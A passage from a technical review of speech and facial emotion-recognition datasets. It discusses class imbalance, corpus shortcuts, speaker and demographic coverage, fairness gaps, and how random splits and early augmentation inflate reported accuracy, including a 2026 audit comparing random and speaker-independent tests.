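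The best order for adding training clips started with the clear matches, then added the clear mismatches, and left the clips without a clear winner until last. On speakers who also appeared in the training data, this raised the average accuracy per emotion from 66.9 percent to 68.3 percent, while random order gave 65.7 percent. The gain is statistically significant over ten runs but about as large as the usual variation between runs. Leaving the 3,699 clear mismatches until the end gave only a small gain, to 67.2 percent.

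## Which emotions and which people the datasets cover

A model's score also depends on how many examples of each emotion a dataset has and who the people in it are. In the table below, the FER2013 counts come from Goodfellow and colleagues, and the speech counts come from Chakrabarty, Bishwas and Chatterjee (2025), *Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition*. Their paper lists 288 neutral clips for RAVDESS, but 192 of these are calm clips, so the table separates calm from neutral, as Livingstone and Russo did.

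| Category | FER2013 | CREMA-D | RAVDESS speech | TESS | SAVEE | Four speech corpora together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4,953 | 1,271 | 192 | 400 | 60 | 1,923 |
| Disgust | 547 | 1,271 | 192 | 400 | 60 | 1,923 |
| Fear | 5,121 | 1,271 | 192 | 400 | 60 | 1,923 |
| Happiness | 8,989 | 1,271 | 192 | 400 | 60 | 1,923 |
| Sadness | 6,077 | 1,271 | 192 | 400 | 60 | 1,923 |
| Surprise | 4,002 | 0 | 192 | 400 | 60 | 652 |
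| Neutral | 6,198 | 1,087 | 96 | 400 | 120 | 1,703 |
| Calm | 0 | 0 | 192 | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| Total | 35,887 | 7,442 | 1,440 | 2,800 | 480 | 12,162 |

### What a rare emotion costs

Happiness makes up 25 percent of FER2013 and disgust 1.5 percent, so a model that never predicted disgust would lose at most 1.5 points of accuracy. It could lose far more unweighted average recall (UAR), which gives each of the seven emotions equal weight. If a model recognised 60 percent of the disgust faces and then stopped predicting disgust, it would lose 0.9 points of accuracy but 60/7 = 8.6 points of UAR.

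Ordinary training pushes a model towards the more common label, because choosing that label for ambiguous faces raises accuracy. FER2013 has nine angry images for every disgusted one, so choosing "disgust" over "anger" improves accuracy only when a face's features are more than nine times as common among disgusted faces as among angry ones. This probably explains why the FER+ network labelled most disgusted faces as angry.

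Researchers can counteract class imbalance by giving errors on rare classes more weight during training, as Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, a comparison of 24 face datasets. If the weight were inversely proportional to class size, one disgust image in FER2013 would count as much as 16 happy ones. The model would then recognize more of the disgusted faces, but it would usually also label more angry faces as disgusted.

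The UAR of a FER2013 model is less precise than its accuracy because the private test set has only 55 disgust images. Each one counts for 0.26 points of UAR, compared with 0.03 for each of the 416 surprise images. If a model's true recall for disgust is 60 percent, chance can move the measured recall by about 13 points either way, which changes the UAR by nearly 2 points.

The same model can look mediocre by UAR and good by accuracy. Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, trained seven networks on four combined collections of web photos, including FER2013. The best network, POSTER, recognised 89 percent of the happy faces and 29 percent of the disgusted ones, and its UAR was 62 percent. In the four collections, 42 percent of the faces are labelled happy and 2 percent disgusted. On a test set with those proportions, POSTER's accuracy would be about 77 percent.

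The speech corpora are much better balanced because their creators decided how many clips to record. SAVEE has twice as many neutral clips as clips of any other emotion, so a model that always answers "neutral" gets 25 percent accuracy and a UAR of 14.3 percent.

### Pooling the four speech corpora

Many researchers combine CREMA-D, RAVDESS, TESS and SAVEE because each is small for machine learning. Chakrabarty and colleagues did so to cover more kinds of voices and recording conditions. The combined dataset has 12,162 clips from 121 speakers, and surprise, with 652 clips, appears to be the only underrepresented emotion.

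The bigger problem is that the two TESS actresses recorded 400 of those 652 surprise clips, or 61 percent, compared with 21 percent of the anger clips. Of the rest, 192 come from RAVDESS and 60 from SAVEE. CREMA-D has no surprise clips.

Pooling TESS with other datasets inflates the score for surprise even if the model is no better at recognising it, because TESS is an easy corpus and makes up a larger share of the surprise clips than of the anger clips. In *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Speech and Audio Embeddings for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Phukan, Buduru and Sharma (2023) reached 99.5 percent accuracy on TESS and 65.8 percent on CREMA-D. Suppose a model recognises every emotion 99 percent of the time in TESS and 65 percent of the time elsewhere. On the pooled data, its recall would be 72 percent for anger and 86 percent for surprise, a 14-point gap caused entirely by the difference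 in TESS's share.

Altheneyan and Alhadlaq (2025), in *Feature selection for emotion recognition in speech*, found a similar gap when they pooled TESS, CREMA-D and RAVDESS. Surprise was one of the two rarest classes, and 68 percent of its clips came from TESS. In one test the model recognised 90 percent of the surprised clips, while its recall for the other seven categories ranged from 51 to 73 percent. The lead was smaller in the version with the best overall accuracy, 64.7 percent, where surprise had an F1 of 0.80 and anger 0.79. Even so, a class with so few examples would normally be among the worst recognised.

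A model can also use signs of which dataset a clip came from. CREMA-D has no clips labelled "surprise", so a model that recognises its recordings can label a breathless voice that could be frightened or surprised as "fear", without having learned how the two emotions differ. This avoids confusing them on the 61 percent of the pool that comes from CREMA-D, but it won't work on a phone call.

It is easy to tell which corpus a clip comes from. Every TESS clip begins with "Say the word", and the other corpora have their own sentences, microphones and rooms. The silence also differs between files. In *Speech emotion recognition using machine learning techniques* (2023), Rezapour Mashhadi and Osei-Bonsu noticed that most of the files in their four datasets had no sound in the first and last second, and cut those seconds off. Altheneyan and Alhadlaq gave all their clips the same sampling rate and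 a length of two seconds, which removes two of the clues but leaves the sentences, rooms and voices.

The speaker's voice is probably a strong clue as well. Phukan and colleagues compared eight networks, each already trained for another purpose, by training small classifiers on their output. The two networks trained to tell speakers apart did best overall. One of them reached 65.8 percent on CREMA-D, while a network trained on unlabelled speech reached 46.0 percent. The researchers suggest that learning to recognise speakers teaches a network about tone, accent and pitch, which also carry emotion.

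That may be right, but knowing the speaker can help a classifier in other ways. Within one corpus, every speaker acts every emotion, so identity alone doesn't reveal the label, but it lets the classifier learn each person's usual pitch and loudness. When corpora are pooled, identity also reveals which corpus a recording comes from, and therefore which labels are possible.

The speaker's sex also becomes a clue to the emotion. If CREMA-D's actors contributed equally, women recorded about 57 percent of the pool's angry clips. They recorded 76 percent of the surprised ones, so a model may associate a high voice with surprise. Chakrabarty and colleagues included TESS partly to stop their model from favouring male voices. TESS raises the share of clips spoken by women from about 45 to 58 percent, but it adds only two voices.

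A researcher could test for these shortcuts by counting how often the model labels CREMA-D's 1,271 fearful clips as surprise. SAVEE's listeners, who could choose surprise, often mistook fear for it, so a model that relies on the sound of the voice should sometimes do the same. If it never does, it has probably learned to recognise the corpus. Removing surprise from the pooled data avoids the problem. Removing TESS instead would leave 252 surprised clips from 28 people.

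Of these datasets, only RAVDESS has a calm category. Viewers sometimes find neutral expressions slightly negative, perhaps because performers aren't sure how to act neutral, so Livingstone and Russo added calm, which they expected to seem mildly positive. When Chakrabarty and colleagues merged calm into neutral, calm clips made up two thirds of RAVDESS's neutral class, and half of those calm clips are the "strong" version. Altheneyan and Alhadlaq kept calm separate, with 192 clips. In one of their tests, the model found 90 percent of the calm clips, but only 45 percent of the clips it labeled calm were actually calm. The two studies' overall scores aren't comparable because one model chose among seven categories and the other among eight.

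### Emotions without a category

None of the five datasets has a category for boredom, contempt or pain, although the FER+ relabelling added contempt. Emo-DB, a German corpus of 535 clips that Phukan and colleagues also used, includes boredom. Among the face datasets that Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared, four include contempt, one includes boredom and sleepiness, and none is listed as having a pain category.

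The acted corpora also have no clips of mixed emotions, such as relief and sadness together, because the actors were asked to show one emotion at a time. RAF-DB, another collection of web photos, has 12 combined categories such as "sadly angry", according to Hosseini and colleagues.

Mild emotions are usually labelled the same way as strong ones. To make their 24 datasets comparable, Gaya-Morey and colleagues merged "annoyed" and "grumpy" into anger, and "amusement" into happiness. FER2013's creators grouped their search keywords in a similar way. A model that outputs "anger" may have learned the category partly from people who were only meant to look grumpy. Its score doesn't measure intensity either. A score of 0.95 for anger means the model scored anger far above the other categories, which can happen with a voice that is only slightly annoyed.

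A model can give one category a high score even when a face or voice fits none of them. The network first calculates a number z for each category, which can be positive or negative, and then converts these numbers into its scores:

score of category k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all categories j)

Suppose a bored voice gets −4 for sadness, −6 for neutral and −8 for each of the other five categories. The formula gives sadness a score of 0.82, the same as it would for 4, 2 and 0, because only the differences between the numbers matter. So sadness scores high by fitting better than the alternatives, even if it fits badly. Rejecting answers with scores below, say, 0.6 would catch some doubtful cases but not this one.

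RAVDESS's raters could answer that no category fitted, but models usually can't. Testing on these datasets doesn't show how often a model labels a bored person as sad, because the datasets include no bored people. A call centre with many bored callers would see errors that the published accuracy doesn't include.

### Who the speakers are

All four speech corpora are in English. The table shows who recorded them.

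| Corpus | Speakers | Age | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 48 men, 43 women | 20–74 | African American, Asian, Caucasian and Hispanic actors |
| RAVDESS | 12 men, 12 women | 21–33 | Neutral North American accent; 20 Caucasian, 2 East Asian, 2 mixed |
| TESS | 2 women | 26 and 64 | From the Toronto area |
| SAVEE | 4 men | 27–31 | British accents |

Of the four datasets, only CREMA-D has a real range of ages and ethnic backgrounds. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* describes this as a deliberate effort to balance the actors. The other three datasets have 30 speakers in total, 29 of whom were between 21 and 33 years old. None of the four includes children. RAVDESS accepted only actors whose first language was English, so a good score on it doesn't show how well a model works for people who speak English with a foreign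 accent.

Ratings also depend on who the listeners are. Livingstone and Russo cite evidence that people recognise emotions better when the speaker belongs to their own cultural group. They recruited their raters, 76 percent of whom were women, from the same region as their actors, so listeners elsewhere might identify the intended emotions less often.

Even CREMA-D is too small to show moderate differences between groups of speakers. Some people are much easier to read than others, as SAVEE's four actors showed. A researcher might test a model on nine men and nine women whose voices it hasn't heard. If the model's accuracy varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured difference between the men and the women has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a real gap of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. Studies often don't look for such gaps. Altheneyan and Alhadlaq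 report results by emotion but not by the speaker's age or sex, and they list the limited diversity of the speakers among their study's weaknesses.

### Who is in the FER2013 photos

FER2013 doesn't record anyone's age, sex or ethnicity. Goodfellow and colleagues don't report how many images came from the searches that named a particular group. Later researchers have had to estimate the dataset's make-up with software.

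Gaya-Morey and colleagues used a program that guesses age and sex, and found people of all ages in FER2013, but mostly adults. Hosseini and colleagues ran a different program, DeepFace, which also guesses race, on four datasets, including FER2013. It classified more than half of the faces in each as White. In all four together, it classified 59 percent of the faces as White, 14 percent as Asian, 10 percent as Latinx, 8 percent as Black, 7 percent as Middle Eastern and 2 percent as Indian. It classified 62 percent as men.

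These are rough estimates, particularly for FER2013, where the software had to estimate race from small grey images. The age estimates also look doubtful, because DeepFace put only 1 percent of the faces above 54 and 0.3 percent below 16, which seems very low for hundreds of thousands of photos from the web. The combined figures are also weak evidence about FER2013, which supplied only about 7 percent of the training images.

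DeepFace's estimates suggest that the labels differ by sex. Across the four datasets, 53 percent of the women are labelled happy and 4 percent angry, compared with 35 and 11 percent of the men. A network can use this difference when a face is ambiguous. If an expression is equally common among happy and angry faces, the odds favour "happy" by 14 to 1 for a woman but only about 3 to 1 for a man.

### Differences in error between groups

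Hosseini and colleagues also measured how much the errors of their seven networks differed between groups. They trained each network on 404,755 images from the four datasets, tested it on 22,858 others, and grouped people using DeepFace's estimates. One measure was the gap in recall between groups. If a network recognised 90 percent of the happy women and 80 percent of the happy men, the gap for happiness would be 10 percentage points. The table gives this gap averaged over the seven expressions, with each network's UAR for comparison.

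| Network | UAR (%) | Gap by age (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap by race (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 57.3 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| ResNet | 54.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 12.0 |
| ViT | 59.2 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 14.7 |
| CLIP | 47.5 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 14.7 |
| POSTER | 62.4 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| CEPrompt | 61.7 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 12.6 |

Every network has its largest gap by race, and the more accurate networks don't have smaller gaps by race or sex. The small gap by age doesn't show that the gap is also small for children or old people, because 98 percent of the faces are in two age groups, 16 to 32 and 33 to 53.

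Some of the race gap is probably due to chance. The formula compares two groups, so with six racial groups the figure is probably the largest gap between any two, and the smallest groups have very few faces labelled with the rare expressions. If the test images had the same mix as the whole collection, only about 23 would show Black people labelled as afraid. With so few images, chance can move a recall near 50 percent by 20 points either way, so POSTER's 25-point race gap for fear is weak evidence of a real difference.

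The results for happiness are more convincing because happy faces are common. Even the smallest group, Indian faces, would have about 137 of them, for a margin of error of about 6 points. ViT's 17-point race gap for happiness is therefore hard to explain by chance.

We can't tell from the gaps whether the networks or the labels are at fault. If the annotators misread one group's expressions more often, a network that read everyone equally well would still match fewer of that group's labels. Errors in DeepFace's guesses could also hide a real gap or, if they depend on things like lighting, create a false one. The published tables give the size of each gap but not which group did worse. For anger, the gap between men and women was 11 to 15 points for four of the seven networks. Women are rarely labelled angry in these datasets, so I would guess that the networks miss anger more often in women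 than in men.

Hosseini and colleagues combine this gap with three other measures into one bias score, which ranks ViT as the most biased network and ResNet as the least. I put less weight on that ranking. One of the other measures, demographic parity, compares how often a network gives each answer for different groups, whether or not the answer is right. Each of the seven networks answered "happy" at rates that differed by 14 to 16 points between men and women. But the share labeled happy differs by 18 points, so a network that matched every label would look more biased on this measure than any of the seven. The ranking also depends heavily on a measure that compares the ratio of missed cases to false alarms. Without it, CLIP would replace ViT as the most biased network.

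## How the test split changes the reported accuracy

FER2013 has a fixed set of test images, but the four speech corpora have no official test set, so researchers choose which recordings to hold back. A random split ignores who is speaking, so clips of the same person can end up in both the training and test data. A speaker-independent split tests the model only on people whose voices were not in the training data. The choice of split can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. One network scored 91.5 percent on RAVDESS with a random split and 55.2 percent on unfamiliar speakers.

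### What a random split gives away

Suppose a researcher trains a model on a random 80 percent of RAVDESS's 1,440 spoken clips and tests it on the other 288. Every actor recorded each combination of sentence, emotion and intensity twice, so for about 230 of the test clips, the other take is in the training set. The training set almost certainly also includes the same actor expressing the same emotion in the other sentence or at the other intensity. Each actor recorded eight clips of every emotion except neutral, and the chance that the other seven all landed in the test set with a given test clip is about 1 in 80,000.

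Training on clips of the test actor helps the model because actors have habits. One actor might whisper when asked for fear, while most of the others whisper for sadness. After a random split, the model trains on about 48 clips of this actor and can learn that a whisper in this voice means fear. In a speaker-independent test, it would have trained only on the other actors and would label the whisper as sadness.

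Researchers often enlarge a small corpus by adding altered copies of its clips, for example with noise or a higher pitch. This augmentation does no harm if they alter only the training clips. But some researchers make the copies before splitting the data. If every clip has three altered copies and a random 80 percent of all the files go into training, about 99 percent of the test files have another version of the same recording in the training set. The model can then score well by recognising recordings it was trained on. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that, in the worst case, most of the test set consists of variants of training examples.

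Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, add a third leak, speaker normalisation. Researchers subtract a speaker's average from each measurement and divide by the speaker's usual variation, which removes the difference between naturally high and low voices. Doing this for a test speaker requires that speaker's test clips. On RAVDESS, Pepino and colleagues reported 84.3 percent with speaker normalisation and 75.7 percent with one average for all speakers. Speaker normalisation doesn't leak labels, but the higher score assumes the system already has dozens of recordings of a new speaker, spread evenly over the emotions.

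Accuracy near 100 percent on acted speech is a reason to check for leaks between the training and test data. Lee and Nadeem (2025) report 99.2 percent on RAVDESS, 99.8 percent on TESS and 89.3 percent on CREMA-D in *Toward Efficient Speech Emotion Recognition via Spectral Learning and Attention*, using only sound and an 80:20 split. They don't mention separating the speakers, or say whether they made noisy and pitch-shifted copies of the recordings before splitting.

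Altered copies can't fully explain these scores. The same network reached 86.3 percent without them on CREMA-D, where listeners matched the intended emotion 41 percent of the time. It used only chroma features, which measure the strength of each of the 12 notes of the musical scale. Adding the copies lowered the score to 71.5 percent, perhaps because shifting the pitch by four semitones moves every note to a different position among the 12.

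Some papers still use random splits. *Speech-Driven Facial Expression Synthesis Using Emotion-Aware Parametric Facial Descriptors* uses a random 70:30 split of RAVDESS. *A Multimodal Adaptive Framework for Social Interaction with the MiRo-E Robot* reports 89 percent on an 80:20 split of RAVDESS, but doesn't say whether any actor was in both parts. The robot will mostly meet people who aren't in RAVDESS, so its users would need the score on actors the model wasn't trained on.

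### The 2026 audit

To measure how much random splits raise reported accuracy, Baah-Mensah and Owusu retrained seven models from five papers, mostly following the original descriptions or code. One, by Pepino and colleagues, is a small classifier trained on the output of wav2vec2, a large network already trained on 960 hours of unlabelled speech. The other six were trained only on the emotion corpora. EmoFormer combines a convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Three small convolutional networks are from one paper by Ahmed and colleagues, and two of them have an extra layer (LSTM or GRU) that tracks how the sound changes over time. The last two are a recurrent network, which processes the sound step by step, and a transformer that processes the sound as an image.

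Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested each model in two ways. The control followed the usual practice, with a random split, the same speakers in training, validation and test, and the original paper's augmentation. They repeated it with three different random splits, or five for wav2vec2. In the strict test, they held out four actors at a time on RAVDESS, and one speaker at a time on SAVEE and on Emo-DB, the German corpus. They kept one more speaker for validation, which left 19 speakers for training in RAVDESS, eight in Emo-DB and two in SAVEE.

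The table gives the accuracy in the control, then in the strict test.

| Model | Altered copies in training | RAVDESS (%) | Emo-DB (%) | SAVEE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 with small classifier | No | 84.7, then 70.8 | 96.8, then 89.9 | 84.4, then 58.8 |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5, then 55.2 | 93.4, then 64.2 | 89.1, then 29.6 |
| Small convolutional network | Yes | 84.7, then 36.9 | 92.5, then 54.9 | 88.1, then 25.0 |
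| The same with LSTM | Yes | 83.1, then 41.0 | 91.7, then 55.4 | 84.4, then 24.8 |
| The same with GRU | Yes | 82.2, then 38.2 | 92.3, then 53.0 | 83.3, then 28.5 |
| Recurrent network | No | 74.2, then 52.1 | 79.0, then 60.0 | 64.4, then 33.0 |
| Image-style transformer | No | 52.4, then 38.5 | 61.7, then 53.4 | 54.9, then 33.1 |

All 21 pairs of model and dataset lost accuracy, from 6.9 points for wav2vec2 on Emo-DB to 63.1 for the small convolutional network on SAVEE. That network got 25 percent on SAVEE, the same as a program that always answers "neutral". Baah-Mensah and Owusu describe the worst SAVEE scores as approaching the 14.3 percent chance level, but the 25 percent baseline is a better comparison for accuracy. By unweighted average recall (UAR), the network did slightly better than the program, at 21 percent against 14.3.

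The control didn't always reproduce the published scores. It came within three points for EmoFormer on EARS, a 107-speaker corpus that the audit used as an extra check. But on RAVDESS, the three small networks averaged 83.3 percent in the control, compared with the 94.0 percent that Ahmed and colleagues published. Their paper leaves out some training settings, so Baah-Mensah and Owusu had to guess them. The audit is therefore good evidence of how the split affects models of these kinds, but weaker evidence of how the original models would have done on unfamiliar speakers.

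### Where the lost points come from

Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute most of the published performance on acted speech to "speaker recognition, not emotion recognition". But recognising the speaker isn't enough to get a high score on these corpora, because each speaker recorded every emotion. In RAVDESS, a program that identified every actor but had no other information would match 8 of an actor's 60 labels, or 13 percent. EmoFormer matched 91.5 percent, so it must have learned something about how emotions sound in those actors' voices.

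A random split therefore leaks each speaker's own way of acting an emotion. Learning this could help a phone recognise its owner's angry voice from labelled recordings, but it wouldn't help a call centre, where the speakers are unfamiliar. The claim about "most" of the performance is also too strong for the audit's own numbers, since 14 of the 21 pairs kept more than half of their accuracy on unfamiliar speakers.

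The two tests differ in more than the speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu first write that augmentation was identical in both, but later explain that they made altered copies before splitting the data in the control, while in the strict test they altered only the training clips and tested on clean recordings. For four of the seven models, the drop in accuracy therefore reflects the loss of both familiar voices and familiar recordings.

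Those four models lost far more than the other three. On RAVDESS, they lost 42.5 points on average, compared with 16.6 for the models without altered copies. The average losses were 35.6 and 11.4 points on Emo-DB, and 59.2 and 26.3 on SAVEE. This doesn't prove that the copies caused the difference, because the models differ in other ways. Of the three without copies, the wav2vec2 model had already been trained on hundreds of hours of other voices, and the other two scored lower in the control, so they had fewer points to lose.

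The EARS results are more direct evidence that the altered copies inflated accuracy. EARS has 749 clips from 107 speakers in seven emotions, which works out to one clip per speaker and emotion. If the clips are distributed that way, a random split can't put a second angry clip by the same speaker in the training set. EmoFormer's accuracy still fell from 80.4 to 49.6 percent on unfamiliar speakers. Knowing a speaker's voice from the other emotions may have helped a little in the control. The altered copies are a likelier cause of most of the drop, since about nine in ten test files would have had another version of the same recording in the training set. Baah-Mensah and Owusu cite EARS as a sign that memorising speakers isn't limited to small corpora, but it is better evidence of the harm done by augmenting before splitting.

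Some of the drop on SAVEE also comes from training on less speech and fewer people. The strict test trained on two men, or 240 clips, while the random splits in the original papers would put 64 to 80 percent of the corpus (307 to 384 clips) in training. RAVDESS doesn't have this problem, because its strict test trained on 19 of 24 actors, or 79 percent of the clips.

A third test would separate the causes by splitting the clips at random, but altering only the training clips and keeping both takes of a sentence on the same side of the split. The difference between that score and the strict one would show how much accuracy comes from training on the test speakers' voices, apart from any gain from near-copies of the test clips.

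Even so, familiar voices clearly matter, because the three models without altered copies lost between 6.9 and 31.4 points. Studies that also use video found drops of a similar size. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, retested six published methods on CREMA-D after separating the actors:

| Method | Actors separated (%) | Actors shared (%) | Loss (points) |
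|---|---|---|---|
| AUG | 65.0 | 80.9 | 15.9 |
| LFM | 63.2 | 80.1 | 16.9 |
| ReconBoost | 61.7 | 75.4 | 13.7 |
| MMPareto | 61.2 | 69.1 | 7.9 |
| InfoReg | 59.7 | 69.0 | 9.3 |
| OGM | 56.7 | 63.4 | 6.7 |

When the test actors were not in the training set, the methods kept the same order, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 17.5 to 8.3 points. About half of the apparent progress from OGM to AUG came from getting better at recognizing emotions in actors who were already in the training set.

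*Multimodal emotion recognition using hybrid deep feature fusion under speaker-independent evaluation* (Ibrahim, Ghoraba and Ghoraba, 2026) tested one model that uses both face and voice on two corpora. On RAVDESS, its accuracy was 95.8 percent with a random split and 48.1 percent on actors it had not been trained on. On CREMA-D, the drop was smaller, from 73.5 to 53.1 percent. The second takes in RAVDESS probably explain part of the difference, because a random split can put one take in the training set and the other in the test set. CREMA-D has a single clip for most combinations of actor, sentence and emotion, so a random split lets the model learn the test actors' styles but rarely gives it a near-duplicate of a test clip. CREMA-D also has 91 actors, which gives a model more variety to learn from.

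Not every model's accuracy falls that far. *Lightweight audio-visual sentiment analysis with dynamic mouth-state modeling and multimodal LLM benchmarking* reports 91.3 percent accuracy on RAVDESS clips by actors in the training set and 84.9 percent on clips by six other actors. Because the drop varies so much between models, a reader who sees 90 percent on a random split of RAVDESS can't tell whether the model would get 85 or 45 percent on new people.

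Tables that compare papers often mix the two kinds of test. Ibrahim and colleagues list their 95.8 percent as the best of eight results on RAVDESS, under a heading that describes all eight as not speaker-independent. But according to their text, two of the other results, 86.7 and 82.4 percent, came from tests on unfamiliar actors. The comparable figure for their model is 48.1 percent, far below both.

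### Corpora with too few speakers

TESS is poorly suited to speaker-independent testing because it has only two speakers, both women. A researcher can train on one actress and test on the other, then swap them, but each model learns from only one person's expressions of emotion, and both scores depend on how similarly the two women act. The experimenter who directed them tried to make their styles similar, so even a good score would be weak evidence of accuracy on other women and no evidence of accuracy on men.

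*VoxEmo* chooses how to split each corpus by its number of speakers. A corpus with fewer than four gets a random split, with 75 percent of the clips for training. Corpora with four to six speakers, such as SAVEE, hold out one speaker at a time, and larger ones, such as RAVDESS and CREMA-D, divide the speakers into four groups. TESS gets a random split, so for each test clip, the training set includes about 150 other words spoken by the same woman in the same emotion. Its score therefore doesn't measure accuracy on new speakers, as the scores for the other three corpora do.

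Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AudioFM*, split TESS by word instead. They trained a classifier on 160 of the 200 words and tested it on the other 40. This tests whether a model can handle words it hasn't heard, but it is an easy test because the same two actresses are in both sets and say "Say the word" before each word. AudioFM, a Google network that learned from unlabelled recordings, got a macro-F1 of 99.8 percent, and AudioMAE, a network from 2022, got 99.0 percent. These scores are so close to 100 percent that the test can't separate good models from better ones.

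Splitting by word also leaves any clue from the recording sessions, such as an actress's distance from the microphone on a given day, in both the training and test clips. Training on one actress and testing on the other would remove this overlap, because their sessions would differ. Li and colleagues also ran that test, to measure separately how well a classifier works on a new speaker.

A test on new speakers may still use sentences from the training data. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) estimates that testing on new sentences as well lowers accuracy by a further 10 to 20 points. It calls such a test impossible on Emo-DB because all ten actors read the same ten sentences, but researchers could hold out a sentence along with a speaker. In RAVDESS, they could train on the "kids" sentence and test on the "dogs" one, though a test with one new sentence would be about as limited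 as a test with one new speaker.

In SAVEE, the words can reveal the label, and a program that memorised each sentence's label would be right for 75 percent of a new speaker's recordings. The six models in the audit that learned only from emotion corpora scored 25 to 33 percent, so they made little use of the words. The wav2vec2 model, whose network has learned enough about speech to tell sentences apart, scored 58.8 percent. The words can't be its only advantage, because it also led the other models by 16 points on RAVDESS, where the words don't reveal the label.

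### Speaker-independent scores on CREMA-D and RAVDESS

CREMA-D and RAVDESS have enough actors for a better test. The table compares recent model scores on actors absent from the training data with how often people identified the intended emotion. The human figures for RAVDESS are averages of the results for normal and strong clips, weighted by the number of clips. All scores are accuracies except those of Li and colleagues, which are macro-F1.

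| Input | Who or what answered | CREMA-D (%) | RAVDESS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | People | 40.9 | 62 |
| Sound only | Li and colleagues, AudioFM | 68.7 | 58.9 |
| Sound only | Baah-Mensah and Owusu, wav2vec2 | Not tested | 70.8 |
| Sound only | Burenko and Vetrov, two networks | 58.2 | Not tested |
| Silent video | People | 58.2 | 72 |
| Silent video | Eing and colleagues | 78.9 | 72.9 |
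| Both | People | 63.6 | 80 |
| Both | Burenko and Vetrov, two networks | 71.1 | Not tested |
| Both | Ibrahim and colleagues | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| Both | *Multimodal Self-Attention Network* | 89.5 | 89.3 |

The video scores come from *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (Eing, Luna-Jiménez and colleagues, 2026), and were produced by small classifiers trained on top of a network that had learned from about two million unlabelled videos. The paper also reports a UAR of 76.4 percent on RAVDESS, which is too high for its accuracy of 72.9 percent. Neutral is the only small class in RAVDESS, so at that accuracy the UAR could be at most 74.6 percent, even if the model recognised every neutral clip. One of the two figures is probably wrong, or the calculation left some clips out.

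The highest scores come from *Multimodal Self-Attention Network with Temporal Alignment for Audio-Visual Emotion Recognition* (2026), which used five-fold cross-validation with separate actors on RAVDESS and an existing split into training and validation actors on CREMA-D. If the researchers also used the validation actors to choose the final model, the 89.5 percent on CREMA-D is slightly too high. Still, scores this far above 80 percent show that a model that uses both face and voice can handle unfamiliar actors, at least on clean studio recordings.

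Speaker-independent tests also differ in which actors they use. Li and colleagues held out 18 actors from CREMA-D, nine men and nine women, and four from RAVDESS. Eing and colleagues divided CREMA-D's actors into five groups and published the lists. TensorFlow, a machine learning library, distributes CREMA-D with a predefined test set of 1,556 clips, or about 19 actors. Some actors' emotions are much easier to recognize than others', so the choice of actors can move a score by several points. In the audit, wav2vec2's accuracy on RAVDESS had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across groups of four test actors. AudioFM's 58.9 percent comes from a single group of four, so it is hard to compare with wav2vec2's 70.8 percent.

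Speech models are about as accurate as human listeners on RAVDESS but far more accurate on CREMA-D, perhaps because CREMA-D includes nearly every recorded clip, whereas RAVDESS includes only the clearest takes.

### What a model that beats listeners has learned

Comparisons between models and people are fair only if both do the same task. *Emotion Classification* (2015) describes a Hungarian study in which the computer reached about 85 percent accuracy on its four best emotions, while people reached 58.3 percent on eight. Random guessing would score 25 percent with four emotions and 12.5 percent with eight, so the two figures are poor evidence of who was better.

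In older studies that gave people and models the same task, people were slightly more accurate or about equal. In *Emotional State Categorization from Speech* (2010), a system recognised the emotion in 62.7 percent of clips from an acted corpus and listeners in 67.3 percent, and both did better on the younger actors. *Towards interpretable emotion recognition* (2025) cites research in which models and people had similar accuracy, made similar confusions and got worse in noise. It concludes that models and people rely on similar cues.

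That conclusion is hard to extend to CREMA-D, where a model reached a macro-F1 of 68.7 percent. As described earlier, listeners clearly favoured a different emotion from the intended one on about half of the clips. If the model were right only on the other clips, its accuracy would be at most 50.3 percent. If its accuracy is in fact close to its macro-F1, it must predict the intended emotion, and so differ from the listeners' choice, on at least 18 percent or so of all clips.

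AudioFM's classifier learned from 5,965 clips labelled with the emotion the actor was told to express. CREMA-D's listeners judged 30 sound-only clips each, and nobody told them which answers were right. An actor asked for sadness may speak only a little more slowly and softly than one asked for a neutral reading. A listener hears both as neutral, but a classifier trained on a thousand examples of each can learn how they differ on average.

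A single cue that separates two emotions by half a standard deviation is enough to tell them apart with about 60 percent accuracy, and five independent cues of that strength together allow about 71 percent. Someone listening to a stranger for three seconds has little reason to weigh five small differences in the way that best predicts which emotion the speaker was told to act.

The model may also have learned patterns unrelated to how emotions sound to people, such as how the actors in this project responded to a director. A speaker-independent test can rule out the habits of individual actors as an explanation for the model's accuracy, but it can't detect these shared patterns, because the held-out actors had the same instructions, setting and 12 sentences.

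A fairer comparison would train people too, by playing them a few hundred labeled clips before the test. Training seems to improve people's scores. For example, a game with feedback made annotators better at guessing FER2013's labels. If trained listeners caught up with the models on CREMA-D, the models' lead would mostly come from having learned how the dataset is labeled. If they didn't, the models would be using sounds that people can't hear or can't learn to use.

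In an application, the right answer depends on what the user wants to know. For someone who needs to know how a voice will come across to other people, the model is wrong when it disagrees with listeners, even if it matches the label. For that purpose, a model that copied the listeners and scored 41 percent on the intended emotions would be better than one that scored 69 percent.

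## What happens when a model meets a different dataset

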